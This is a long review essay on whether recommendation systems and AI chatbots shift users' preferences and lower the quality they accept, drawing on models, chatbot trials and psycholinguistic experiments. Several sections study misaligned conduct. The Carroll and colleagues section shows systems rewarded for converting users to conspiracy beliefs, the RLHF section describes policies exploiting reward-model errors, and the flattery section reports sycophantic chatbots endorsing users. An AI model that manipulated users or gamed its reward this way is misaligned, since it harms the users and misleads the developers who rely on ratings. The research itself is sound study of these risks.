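Suppose a user rates an item 0.2 and the feed shows it to her repeatedly, with a step size of 0.1. Her rating rises to 0.47 after ten showings, 0.81 after twenty and 0.99 after forty, although the item has not improved. A company that judged its recommendations by ratings would conclude that they had become nearly perfect, even though repeatedly showing her any other item she mildly liked could have raised its rating just as much.

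In this model, however, people never get used to things they dislike. A user who rates an item −0.2 likes it less each time she sees it, until her rating approaches −1. For people to come to accept poor output, their dislike would have to weaken with repeated exposure instead.

Dean and Morgenstern propose that feeds be designed to leave users' tastes where they started. Always showing the item closest to a user's taste fails, because her taste gradually moves to that item. A random mixture of items can work if their effects on her taste cancel out. This requires a varied catalogue and a good estimate of her original taste.

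In the model in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025), users can also protect themselves by declining to click. Each user's original opinion keeps pulling her back. Suppose opinions run from −1 to 1, and each new opinion is a weighted average of her original opinion (0.4), her latest opinion (0.2) and the recommendation (0.4). A user who starts at −1 and always clicks on content at +1 ends up at 0. If she gradually stops clicking, she returns to −1. This return is built into the equations, so the model shows what such users could achieve but doesn't establish whether real people are like them.

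*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) simulated three effects known from psychology: liking things more because they are familiar, repeating what has been rewarding, and returning to a baseline after a change. The results differed enough to matter for system design. Which effect is modeled also matters for whether standards fall, because familiarity could make poor output more acceptable, while a return to baseline would limit any change.

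The users in these models face a single system, while *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) considers people who choose among several. The researchers fine-tuned pairs of identical language models on simulated feedback. One copy received 90% of its feedback from Democrats, and the other received 90% from Republicans. The two copies then gave different answers to 12% to 41% of new survey questions on which the parties strongly disagree, depending on the model family. In a smaller test, giving both copies feedback from the whole population reduced the share of differing answers from 31.9% to 3.8%.

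In such a market, each system could earn high approval by attracting people who already agree with it, even if no individual had changed.

### Systems that gain by changing their users

In the models described so far, drift is a side effect. Carroll and colleagues ask when a system would increase its reward by changing the user's preferences.

Researchers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states of the world, the actions open to the system, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores the results. Carroll and colleagues extend this to a "dynamic reward Markov decision process" by adding the user's "cognitive state", which covers her preferences, beliefs and moods. This state determines how she scores each action, and the system's actions can change it.

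In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories at first and scores the first one −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one +100. If doing nothing scores 0 each round, ten rounds of it total 0, while ten rounds of conspiracy theories total −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. A developer who assumes that Bob's preferences are fixed adds up his scores from before and after the change, so training rewards the system for converting him.

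The difficulty is deciding which Bob should do the scoring. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers. Applied to ten rounds that start with Bob as a non-believer, they work out as follows:

| Notion of alignment | Whose scores count | Best action for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at each moment | Show conspiracy theories (800) | Often rewards influence |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end | Show conspiracy theories (1,000) | Ignores his earlier objections |
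| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | Do nothing | Can entrench early preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Those Bob would have given without the system | Do nothing | Gives up on helping him develop further |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's at each moment, with influence ruled out | Do nothing | Often too cautious |
| Myopic reward | Bob's at each moment, looking one step ahead | Do nothing | Misses long-term harm |
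| Privileged reward | Those of whichever Bob the designer considers right | Depends on the designer | Needs a contested value judgement |
| ParetoUD | Those of every possible Bob, none of whom may lose out | Do nothing | May allow no action at all |

Initial reward looks safe here only because Bob starts as a non-believer. If he already believed in conspiracy theories, the system would keep showing them, and would convert him again if he changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Dean and Morgenstern's goal of keeping tastes where they started has a similar weakness, since people may have good reasons to change their tastes.

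A system that looks only one step ahead can also go wrong. In another example, clickbait raises a user's satisfaction now but makes her lose faith in the recommendations. A short-sighted system keeps serving it, while one that plans further ahead avoids it. But Carroll and colleagues prove that a system that maximizes a user's scores over a long enough period will cause a lasting change in her preferences if that change would lead to higher average scores. The proof covers a simplified case with two sets of preferences and assumes that the system finds the best strategy, which real training may not do.

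The equations alone are not enough to determine which influence is acceptable. Replacing the conspiracy theories with physics lessons that Bob finds tedious at first would leave the numbers unchanged, but the influence would then be good teaching. The same question applies to standards, since a user who stops minding an assistant's mistakes may have become sensibly tolerant or may have lost something she valued.

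### Steering the reward model

A system can also change the standard it is scored against without changing people's preferences. In ordinary RLHF, a reward model scores the system's output, and developers often retrain that model on people's ratings of the latest output. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) show in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* how this can go wrong even if human preferences stay the same.

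The system's current outputs determine the data the next reward model learns from. Standard training does not account for this effect and treats the current reward model as permanent. It pushes the system toward outputs the reward model overrates, and these then make up much of the data for the next reward model. Gauthier and colleagues argue that retraining can reinforce the reward model's errors instead of correcting them, a failure they call alignment collapse. They found it particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted.

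Their remedy, foresighted policy optimization, adjusts each output's score for its effect on the reward model. In the simplest case, the adjustment is

−(predicted reward − true value) × sensitivity

where sensitivity measures how strongly the reward model's prediction responds to changes in its parameters. An overrated output loses points. Developers don't know the true value, so a practical version looks at how the predicted reward changed the last time they retrained the reward model. If an answer's score fell from 7 to 6, the reward model had probably overrated it, and the adjustment lowers its score further.

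In a test with a small language model, a second model stood in for human preferences and a third judged the results on 817 questions. Excluding ties, the version that had access to the second model's preferences when choosing answers beat standard training in 63% of comparisons. The practical version, without that access, won 55% (242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties). Most of the benefit therefore depended on information that developers lack.

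This is a proxy gap, and someone who saw only the reward model's scores could easily mistake it for users becoming less demanding.

### Favoured features and demanded quality

Most of these models describe which features people favour but do not represent a minimum acceptable quality. The choice rule, for example, depends only on the differences between rewards, so if every candidate gets worse by the same amount, users choose as before. Rewards of −0.6 and −0.4 produce the same choices as 0.4 and 0.6. Reward models that developers train on choices between two answers have the same limitation. Such data can show that people prefer one answer to another, but not that they would have rejected both a year ago.

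A model can represent a standard only if its users can refuse everything on offer. Users in Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's model can do this, but they refuse to protect their opinions and would turn down excellent content too. A simple alternative is to make the chance that a user accepts an output depend on its quality minus her standard, using the same kind of formula as the choice rule. Acceptance, like satisfaction scores, would then stay the same if quality and her standard fell by the same amount.

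Quality can be one of the features. A and B could be careful and careless answers, and drift could then make people prefer careless ones. But if users start out preferring careful answers, selection makes those more common, and drift eventually strengthens the preference. If users cannot tell the two apart, selection leaves the proportions unchanged. In either case, quality falls only if something else lowers it.

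Quality may fall because worse output is easier to produce. When Wei and colleagues repeated their experiment with a different type of image generator, the pictures became blurrier over successive rounds because training errors accumulated. The simulated users' preferences did not change. They selected pictures by subject, so their choices did not directly reward sharpness.

Worse output may also be cheaper to produce. In the two-output example, the preference weight is 0.6 on careful answers and 0.4 on careless ones, with an equal number of each at the start. Suppose the company's savings from careless answers cut the odds of a careful one by about a quarter each round. Selection raises those odds by only 22%, too little to make up for the cut. With fixed preferences, careful answers fall to 27% of the output after ten rounds, even though users still prefer them. If preferences follow the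 output with β = 0.1, users come to prefer careless answers by the sixth round, and careful answers fall to 6% by the tenth. Without the cost savings, the same users and rate of drift would have produced 93% careful answers.

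## Experiments on how using AI changes what people want from it

Models of retraining assume that people's preferences move toward what a system gives them. To test this, researchers have had people talk to chatbots for days or weeks and recorded how their opinions changed. Most of these experiments involve friendly, flattering or comforting chatbots, so they are better evidence of what people want from an AI system than of how bad an answer they would accept.

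### Getting used to a friendly chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some participants got a "relationship-seeking" version, which joked, claimed feelings and experiences of its own, and tried to build a bond with the user, while others got a formal, cold "relationship-avoiding" version.

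Every version used the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers found a direction in those numbers that separates friendly replies from impersonal ones (a steering vector), and added or subtracted it in measured amounts. Their scale ran from −1 for the coldest version to +1 for the warmest, with the ordinary model at 0. They also randomly assigned each participant a topic, either personal matters or UK policy, and a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations.

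After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100. In the first session they found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the change came from people finding the cold versions more engaging over time.

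Adaptive expectations would produce this pattern. A chatbot that is friendlier than expected raises expectations and then seems less special, while a cold one lowers them and then disappoints less. If people's expectations moved a fixed share of the way toward the chatbot's actual friendliness after each session, that share would be about 5%. The result fits less well with Dean and Morgenstern's model of recommendation feeds, in which people who like something at first like it more each time they see it.

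Friendliness may also get repetitive, and users of a plain chatbot may learn what it is good for. The researchers could have switched people to the other version at the end of the month to see whether their taste in chatbots had changed or only their opinion of the one they had. Dropout is unlikely to explain the result, because 91% of those who began the conversations stayed to the last session and the dropout rate did not differ between versions.

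Ratings of helpfulness did not diverge. Over the whole month, the warm versions led by 0.2 points (margin of error about ±2), and the trend over time was not significant. But users may not notice every fault when they rate helpfulness. On a standard test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, steering the model from slightly below the trial's range of warmth to slightly above it raised its score from 37% to 89%. Participants may have met more flattery from the warm versions, but they did not rate those versions as less helpful.

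Developers usually collect ratings after single conversations, when a warm manner is most appealing. A company that compared these versions on first-session ratings would have seen an advantage for the warm chatbot nearly three times as large as the one that remained a month later. It would have overestimated how much users would keep enjoying the warm chatbot, even though no one's standard had fallen.

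Participants found a warmth setting of about +0.5 the most engaging and liked the warmest version less. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were friendlier, with the typical 2025 model at about +0.28.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure someone takes in an experience, from wanting, the desire to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but in addiction a person can want something more while enjoying it less.

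Among acceptance signals, a thumbs-up measures something close to liking, while continued use is closer to wanting. A company that saw people using its chatbot more could easily conclude, perhaps wrongly, that they were enjoying it more.

Kirk and colleagues measured wanting by asking participants each week how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. Users of the warm versions scored 6 points higher on average. Sadness rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster for the warm ones. Over the same period, participants came to feel less understood by the chatbot and less connected to it. But most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, so it may have been a reaction to losing the chatbot soon rather than a steadily growing attachment.

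The study also tested attachment by measuring whether people would spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. At the end, participants learned that its servers would shut down, and they could either say goodbye or finish immediately for the same pay. About 44% said goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as in a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to the chatbot in only one session. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups, and the warm versions did not draw significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones overall.

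After a month of repeated use, users of the warm versions rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future about 6 points higher than users of the cold versions did. Among people who had only one session, the difference a month later was about 1 point and not statistically significant. Repeated use therefore seems to have created some of the demand, although it had no measurable benefit for users' emotional or social health.

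Liking fell while wanting rose for 23% of participants. Both rose for 45%, both fell for 18%, and liking rose while wanting fell for 14%. These figures reflect only the direction of each change, so a slight decline in liking counts the same as a steep one. Warmth made it somewhat more common for liking to fall while wanting rose, with one extra case for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one. There was one extra case for every 11 people who discussed personal matters with a warm version, compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one.

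A person can miss a chatbot without thinking its answers are good enough. Attachment could still contribute to standard drift, because someone who would be sad to lose a chatbot has a reason to keep using it even if she notices its faults.

### Choosing an AI to confide in

Using an AI system can also change which matters people bring to it. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, studied this with 1,951 people in a survey and two experiments. In the experiments, participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant, a stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them an AI or a human listener, regardless of their preference, and told them which it was. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Human and AI listeners received the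 same instructions to be supportive, and each conversation lasted five minutes.

Afterward, 70.1% of people who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The odds of choosing AI were about 2.8 times as high. The effect appeared whether people had initially chosen an AI or a human.

Most of the gap arose because the people who talked to a person moved away from AI. Before the conversations, about 68% of those who went on to talk to an AI had chosen an AI, as had about 62% of those who went on to talk to a person. Afterward, the first group had moved about 2 points toward AI and the second about 17 points away from it. These changes are approximate because the two questions were worded slightly differently. Even so, a five-minute conversation with a kind stranger seems to have changed more people's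 minds than one with a kind chatbot.

Participants in both groups had good reason to update their expectations. Those who talked to an AI raised their rating of its emotional support by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale. Those who talked to a person found their partner 1.23 points less judgemental than they had expected. In service research terms, participants were correcting their forecasts. A person who plans to use a chatbot again because it was more comforting than she expected has not started to accept worse comfort.

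The experiments also show that approval can depend on who is judging. Only participants who had wanted an AI rated the AI conversations above the human ones. Among people who had chosen an AI, those who got one were 1.2 points more satisfied, on a seven-point scale, than those who got a human. Among people who got an AI, those who had wanted a human liked the conversation less than those who had wanted the AI, although an automated check found the AI's replies equally empathetic for both groups. A chatbot's ratings could therefore rise because sceptical users leave, even if its answers stay the same.

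Shi and colleagues worked with OpenAI on a 28-day trial to see whether preferences also shift over a longer period. They analysed data from 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day about assigned personal topics, assigned non-personal topics, or anything they liked. At the start and end, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and could pick more than one option.

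| Conversation topics | Would choose AI, day 1 | Would choose AI, day 28 | Would choose a human, day 1 | Would choose a human, day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| All participants | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

The paper's abstract states that preferences shifted only when conversations turned personal, and preferences did change little among people who stuck to non-personal topics. But the shift toward AI was nearly as large in the open-ended group as in the personal-conversation group, even though only about 10% of the open-ended group's conversations were about emotional support. People can therefore become more willing to confide in a chatbot without doing so every day.

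Participants in the non-personal group opened ChatGPT just as regularly as the others, but their results stayed flat, so familiarity with the product alone cannot explain the change in the other groups. People apparently have to experience a particular kind of help before they want more of it, as one would expect if they were learning what the system could do.

The size of the effect is less certain. The groups already differed on the first day, by more than random assignment would usually produce, and the analysis covers only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. The researchers adjusted for initial preferences, but the shift would still look larger than it was if participants who disliked confiding in a chatbot were more likely to drop out of the personal group.

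### Flattery

A chatbot that approves of whatever its users have done gives them bad advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026). They then tested how such endorsement affected people in three experiments with 2,405 participants.

In two of the experiments, people imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other.

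Participants rated the flattering replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering source more and were more willing to return to it, by about 13% in the conversations about real conflicts. In those conversations, flattery made people 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to make amends. The effects on judgement were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

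The experiments had no neutral condition, because every reply either took the user's side or disapproved of what the user had done. Some of the difference may therefore come from people's dislike of criticism rather than the appeal of flattery.

This looks like a proxy gap, since people gave the highest approval to the advice that served them worst. They were exposed to it only once, so they had no time to get used to it. Many also seem to have missed the flattery. Participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair", and Stanford University (2026) notes in an account of the research that the models rarely told users outright that they were right. One user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. When he asked about it, the model replied in measured, academic language that he seemed to want to understand the relationship better.

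Warning people that a reply came from an AI did little to reduce its influence. In one experiment, participants who believed an AI had written the reply rated it lower than those who believed a person had, but it influenced their judgement just as strongly. Cheng and colleagues did not mark the flattery and ask participants to rate the reply again, so their results don't show whether participants would have objected to the flattery once they saw it.

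In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral chatbot and followed people for longer. Over three weeks, 1,364 participants either had twelve conversations about personal decisions with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. Those with the flattering chatbot felt more understood over time, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations.

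That conflicts with the trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which people felt less understood by their chatbots every week. The studies used different language models and questions, and one varied flattery while the other varied friendliness, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the conflict. People evidently tire of some appealing traits faster than others.

The flattering chatbot also lowered people's satisfaction with their real-world social interactions. Its users rated their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 among users of the neutral chatbot, although they spent just as much time with others. If satisfaction is quality minus expectation, and their friends were behaving as before, then they had come to expect more from their friends. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from an AI can raise people's standards for human relationships. The difference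 is small, but people may have become more demanding of human company, which is the opposite of the usual worry that standards fall.

It could still make users less critical of the AI itself. Friends give users a way to check its advice, because they may object where a flattering chatbot agrees. By the end of the three weeks, users of the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. If they consult friends less, they will less often hear that the chatbot's advice was bad.

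In a separate study, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. They said that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than those who chose another chatbot to say that it gave the most useful advice. Some of them probably wanted company more than advice, and people who want to feel understood can choose a flattering chatbot without lowering their standard for advice. Each trial conversation was also only three exchanges long, too short for the appeal to wear off.

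### Whether anyone's standard fell

None of these experiments meets all four conditions for establishing standard drift:

| Study | Same people before and after | Same items | Same purpose | Better alternative on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues, four weeks | Yes | No, new conversations each day | Broadly | No |
| Shi and colleagues, five minutes | Yes | No, a choice of future partner | Yes | A human stranger, not necessarily better |
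| Shi and colleagues, 28 days | Yes | No, a choice of future partner | Yes | Other people, not necessarily better |
| Cheng and colleagues | No, one exposure | No | Yes | No |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks | Yes | No, new conversations each time | Broadly | No |

None of these studies had users rate the same item again later, so a rise in ratings may simply reflect better conversations. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a 14-day trial of a companion chatbot, reports that users' average helpfulness ratings rose from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second, while their opening messages shrank by about 3% a day. Users may have become content with less, but the chatbot remembered earlier sessions and may have needed less explanation from them.

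People can also change what they use a chatbot for. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) analysed a three-week trial of flattering, balanced and challenging chatbots. Users of the flattering chatbot increasingly asked it to interpret them and their relationships, while users of the challenging one increasingly asked it to evaluate them. The overall trends did not differ significantly between the chatbots, so flattery may not have caused the change. Still, users may be rating a different kind of help in the third week than in the first.

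One test comes close to measuring acceptance of bad work. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. After the fifth session, they had to submit plausible new uses for a household item, and the AI offered them some impossible ones. They believed that part of their bonus depended on submitting only plausible ideas, so they had a reason to reject the rest. But they took the test only once, so it cannot show whether five days of use had made them less strict.

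A decisive trial could give people a similar test before and after they use an AI assistant. Researchers would randomly assign them either a careful assistant or one that makes frequent mistakes, for the same kind of work. In both tests, everyone would see the same saved answers, each beside a better version, and say which they would refuse to use. Half of the saved answers would have their faults marked.

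Suppose people initially refuse 60% of the faulty answers, and those with the careless assistant later refuse only 50% while the others still refuse 60%. If refusals fall only when the faults are unmarked, users have become worse at spotting mistakes. If refusals also fall when the faults are marked, and comprehension has not improved, users' standard has dropped. With one judgement from each person, researchers would need about 385 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting this 10-point difference. Kirk and colleagues had about 400 people for each version of their chatbot.

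But the trial would probably have to last longer than a month. If users' standards adapted to a fixed level of quality as fast as those of the employees at NatWest's lending centre did, a four-week trial would capture only about a fifth of the eventual change, and a six-month trial about three-quarters.

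## Experiments on how exposure moves judgements of quality

Linguists and psychologists have run simpler experiments on whether flawed things come to seem less flawed with exposure. They show people the same kind of item repeatedly, sometimes hundreds of times, and record how their judgements change. The items are usually odd sentences or coloured dots, so the results apply to AI output only by analogy.

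### Sentences that start to sound better

Most English speakers find "Who does John wonder whether Mary likes?" odd when they first read it. Linguists who study such sentences have long complained that the sentences stop sounding odd to them after a while. In syntactic satiation, people rate a faulty kind of sentence higher after repeated exposure to it.

In *An Experimental Investigation of Syntactic Satiation Effects* (2000), William Snyder tested whether repeated exposure makes faulty sentences seem more acceptable. He asked 22 students to mark 50 sentences as acceptable or not, in five blocks of ten. Each block contained three good sentences and one example of each of seven faulty types. He then compared the number of "yes" answers in the first two blocks with the number in the last two. Acceptance rose clearly for two of the faulty types and marginally for a third.

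Later experiments gave conflicting results on which sentence types improve, and some showed no improvement. Lu, Frank and Degen (2024), in *A Meta-analysis of syntactic satiation in extraction from islands*, combined 25 experiments. They converted all ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, estimated how much each type's rating rose per repetition, and gave more weight to more precise estimates.

| Faulty sentence | Gain in Snyder's experiment | Gain across the experiments |
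|---|---|---|
| Who does John wonder whether Mary likes? | Yes | Yes |
| Who does Mary believe the claim that John likes? | Yes | Yes |
| What does John know that a bottle of fell on the floor? | Marginal | Yes |
| Who did John talk with Mary after seeing? | No | Yes |
| Who does Mary think that likes John? | No | Yes |
| Who does John want for Mary to meet? | No | Yes |
| How many did John buy books? | No | No |

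The "whether" questions gained about 0.030 per repetition and the "bottle" type about 0.017. At a steady rate, the "bottle" type would gain a full point on a seven-point scale after ten repetitions, roughly the original gap between such sentences and good ones. However, Lu and colleagues warn that satiation is probably strongest early on. They also found weak signs that journals had favoured positive results for the "whether" and "believe the claim" types.

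"How many did John buy books?" never improved. Lu and colleagues suggest that people may resist a faulty sentence if they can easily think of a correct one with the same meaning, such as "How many books did John buy?" This would fit the idea that an outside reference keeps a standard from shifting. But two of the types that did improve have equally obvious corrections. "Who does Mary think that likes John?" only needs to lose "that", and "Who does John want for Mary to meet?" only needs to lose "for". If better versions protect people's judgement, people may have to see those versions rather than just be able to think of them.

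### How long the change lasts

*Long-term effects of repeated exposure to Subject Island constructions* (Chaves and Francis, 2024) tested questions such as "Which politician does the son of sometimes socialize with Clint Eastwood's ex-wife?" Participants rated some of these questions, read more of them in a second task, and then rated a new set. Three weeks later, 52 of the 72 participants repeated the procedure with different sentences.

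Within the first session, ratings rose by about half a standard deviation of each person's ratings. The new set used different words, so people had got used to the construction rather than to particular sentences. After three weeks, ratings were still 0.17 standard deviations above their starting point, about a third of the original gain. Returning participants also rated the construction 0.19 higher than newcomers who saw the same sentences.

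Snyder found no such lasting effect for this construction in 2022, but he found one for "whether" questions after four weeks. His participants saw only five examples of each type per session, compared with 18 in the newer study.

Chaves and Francis also included sentences with plain errors, such as "Which boat does the report unexpectedly reveal that the soldiers were thinking?" At the start, people rated these about as low as the odd questions. Three weeks later they rated them even lower, while their ratings of ordinary good sentences rose. The sentences differed between sessions, which may explain some of these changes, but nothing suggests that people had become more lenient about errors in general.

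People may adjust to a particular source. Chaves and Francis describe an experiment by Lu, Lassiter and Degen (2021) in which listeners' ratings of odd questions rose more when the speaker was the same as before. These listeners may have changed only what they expected from that speaker, and users could adjust to one assistant's habits in the same way.

### What changes in the reader

Linguists disagree about why ratings rise, and only one of their explanations comes close to a lower standard.

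The first is that odd sentences get easier to understand with practice, which gives readers a good reason to rate them higher. The "bottle" type gained 0.024 per repetition in experiments that printed a plain statement next to each question to help readers see what it meant, compared with 0.011 in experiments without the statement.

Another explanation is that people loosen the grammatical rule itself, so they still see the fault clearly but no longer count it as one. This resembles standard drift, but grammar is an unusual case because it has no measure of quality apart from what speakers accept. If every English speaker came to accept "Who does John wonder whether Mary likes?", it would be correct English, whereas a mistranslated dosage would still be wrong even if every reader got used to it.

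Ratings could also rise because of how people use the scale. Jon Sprouse argued in 2009 that participants try to give roughly equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. In Snyder's experiment, 35 of the 50 sentences were faulty, so anyone aiming for balance would have drifted toward "yes" without changing their mind about any sentence. This can't be the whole explanation, because Chaves and Francis used equal numbers of good and bad sentences and still found that ratings rose.

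In *Middle ratings rise regardless of grammatical construction*, Brown, Fanselow and colleagues doubt that particular constructions matter much. They ran one experiment in German and two in English, each with 48 people who rated 372 sentences, from perfect to meaningless, on a seven-point scale. Among middling sentences, such as "Most people like very much a cup of tea in the morning", ratings of most types rose by about half a point early in the session and then levelled off, whatever was wrong with the sentence. Ratings of the best and worst types hardly changed.

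The two studies conflict, since the plain errors in Chaves and Francis's experiment started at almost the same level as the odd questions but did not clearly improve. But the estimated gain for plain errors in the first session was 0.21, with a margin of error of about 0.4 either way, so they might have improved nearly as much as the odd questions did. The stronger evidence for a difference is that ratings of plain errors fell over the following three weeks.

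Brown and colleagues also consider the mere-exposure effect. Robert Zajonc found in 1968 that people rate nonsense words more favourably after seeing them more often, even without a reward for doing so. If exposure worked equally for all material, the meaningless sentences should have improved too, but "The ink was for spilled" sounded as bad at the end as at the start. Familiarity also does not always increase liking, since ratings of the warm chatbots fell over time in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

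Ratings did rise for one group of very bad sentences, including "Student must read much book for they become clever." At first, participants rated these as low as the meaningless ones. Brown and colleagues think that participants later noticed how much worse the meaningless sentences were, and rated the others higher to show the difference.

### When faults become common or rare

Comparisons of this kind can change what people count as an example of something. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. At first, half of the dots came from the blue half of the range. When that share dropped to 6% for some students, they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

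Warning people about the drop didn't prevent this. Telling them to be consistent and offering $10 to the five most consistent participants didn't prevent it either, although the offer appears to have weakened the effect. In two further experiments, students judged neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and rejected more borderline research proposals when unethical ones became rare.

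For someone checking an assistant's answers, the concept is "faulty answer". If serious faults become rare, she may start to object to small ones, which would raise her standard. Her standard would fall only if faults became common and her concept of a fault narrowed.

Levari and colleagues tested narrowing in only one experiment, in which 22 students judged dots. As the share of dots from the blue half rose from 6% to 50%, students became less likely to call a borderline dot blue. By the researchers' estimates, this narrowing was about two-thirds as strong as the widening in the first experiment, but the margins of error overlap, so the two could be equally strong. Either way, the experiment doesn't support the idea that people become more lenient more readily than they become stricter.

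Students who saw the same mixture throughout judged the dots the same way after hundreds of repetitions as they had at the start. Satiation appears even when the mixture of sentences stays the same, so it probably has a different cause. If the dot experiment is the better guide to how people judge AI output, a user's judgement should change when the output gets better or worse, but not from repeated exposure alone.

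Judgements of people's bodies may shift in a similar way. *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization of thin* (Dolan, 2022) describes an experiment in which seeing a disproportionate number of thin bodies changed what women considered a normal weight.

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. People searching for something rare, such as a weapon in luggage scans, miss a larger share of their targets than people searching for something common. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) compared the two findings and concluded that feedback was critical to the difference. In the dot experiments, nobody told participants whether they were right, and the borderline dots had no right answer. A user whose assistant rarely errs might therefore become fussier about small slips or overlook the occasional serious mistake.

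### Judging by comparison

According to Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory (1964), people judge new things as above or below a kind of average of what they have experienced. This is close to the idea that satisfaction is quality minus expectation.

Allen Parducci proposed in 1965 that two comparisons matter: where an item lies between the worst and best that a person has seen, and how it ranks among the rest. If both count equally and each runs from 0 to 1, then

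judgement = ½ × position between worst and best + ½ × rank

Suppose three people each judge the same answer, worth 60 points, and have seen different sets of five answers that include it:

| Answers seen | Average | Position | Rank | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 45, 50, 55, 60 | 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 40, 45, 50, 60, 90 | 57 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 40, 60, 80, 85, 90 | 71 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

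The first person has seen only mediocre answers and thinks this one is as good as answers get. The second has seen nearly the same answers, but one of them was excellent, which lowers her judgement of this one to 0.58. The third is used to good answers and thinks this one is poor.

If users judged by rank alone and always rejected the worst fifth of what they saw, the approval rate would be 80% whether the answers were excellent or terrible. Real judgements are not that relative, since the students in Levari's experiments went on calling very blue dots blue and very purple ones purple. Their judgements shifted in the borderline cases, where an assistant's quality could also slip without much protest.

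But the first person in the table may well drop the 60-point answer as soon as she sees one worth 90, so her high rating does not prove her standard is low.

### Graders who revise their criteria

People who grade AI output for a living also change their minds while grading. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shreya Shankar and colleagues, 2024) studied nine industry practitioners using EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build automatic checks of a language model's output. It suggests criteria, has the user grade some outputs, and searches for checks that agree with those grades.

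The practitioners needed criteria to grade outputs, but they worked out their criteria by grading, which Shankar and colleagues call "criteria drift". They added criteria when they met failures they had not foreseen, and reinterpreted existing ones to fit the model's behaviour. Some criteria seemed to depend on which outputs a person had seen.

Adding a criterion makes the grader stricter and is usually a sign of learning. Reinterpreting one is harder to classify. Suppose a grader wants a model to list the organizations mentioned in a news story, and at first requires every entry to be a proper name. After thirty lists, she begins to pass entries such as "the central bank". She may have learned that her first rule was a bad one, because a reader would want the central bank on the list. Or she may have got tired of failing the model for the same mistake and adjusted her demands to what it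 can do, which is accommodation.

Her grades would look the same whether she had learnt something or only accommodated the model. Asking for her reasons would help, though people easily rationalize giving up. A better check is to show her lists from another source, such as a human editor. If she has learnt something, she should mark the editor's list down for omitting "the central bank". If she has only accommodated the model, she will prefer the editor's list of proper names when she sees it beside the model's list.

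Shankar and colleagues showed that criteria change during grading, but not whether standards rise or fall, because they did not set out to measure whether their nine participants became more lenient overall.

### The compressed-music dispute

Years of exposure may affect how listeners judge sound quality. MP3 files save space by discarding parts of a recording that listeners aren't expected to miss, but at low-quality settings the loss can be audible. In 2009, the technology publisher O'Reilly reported on an informal test by Jonathan Berger, a music professor at Stanford. Each year he played recordings in different formats to his new students, and each year more of them preferred the MP3s. He suggested that they had grown used to the "sizzle" that compression adds.

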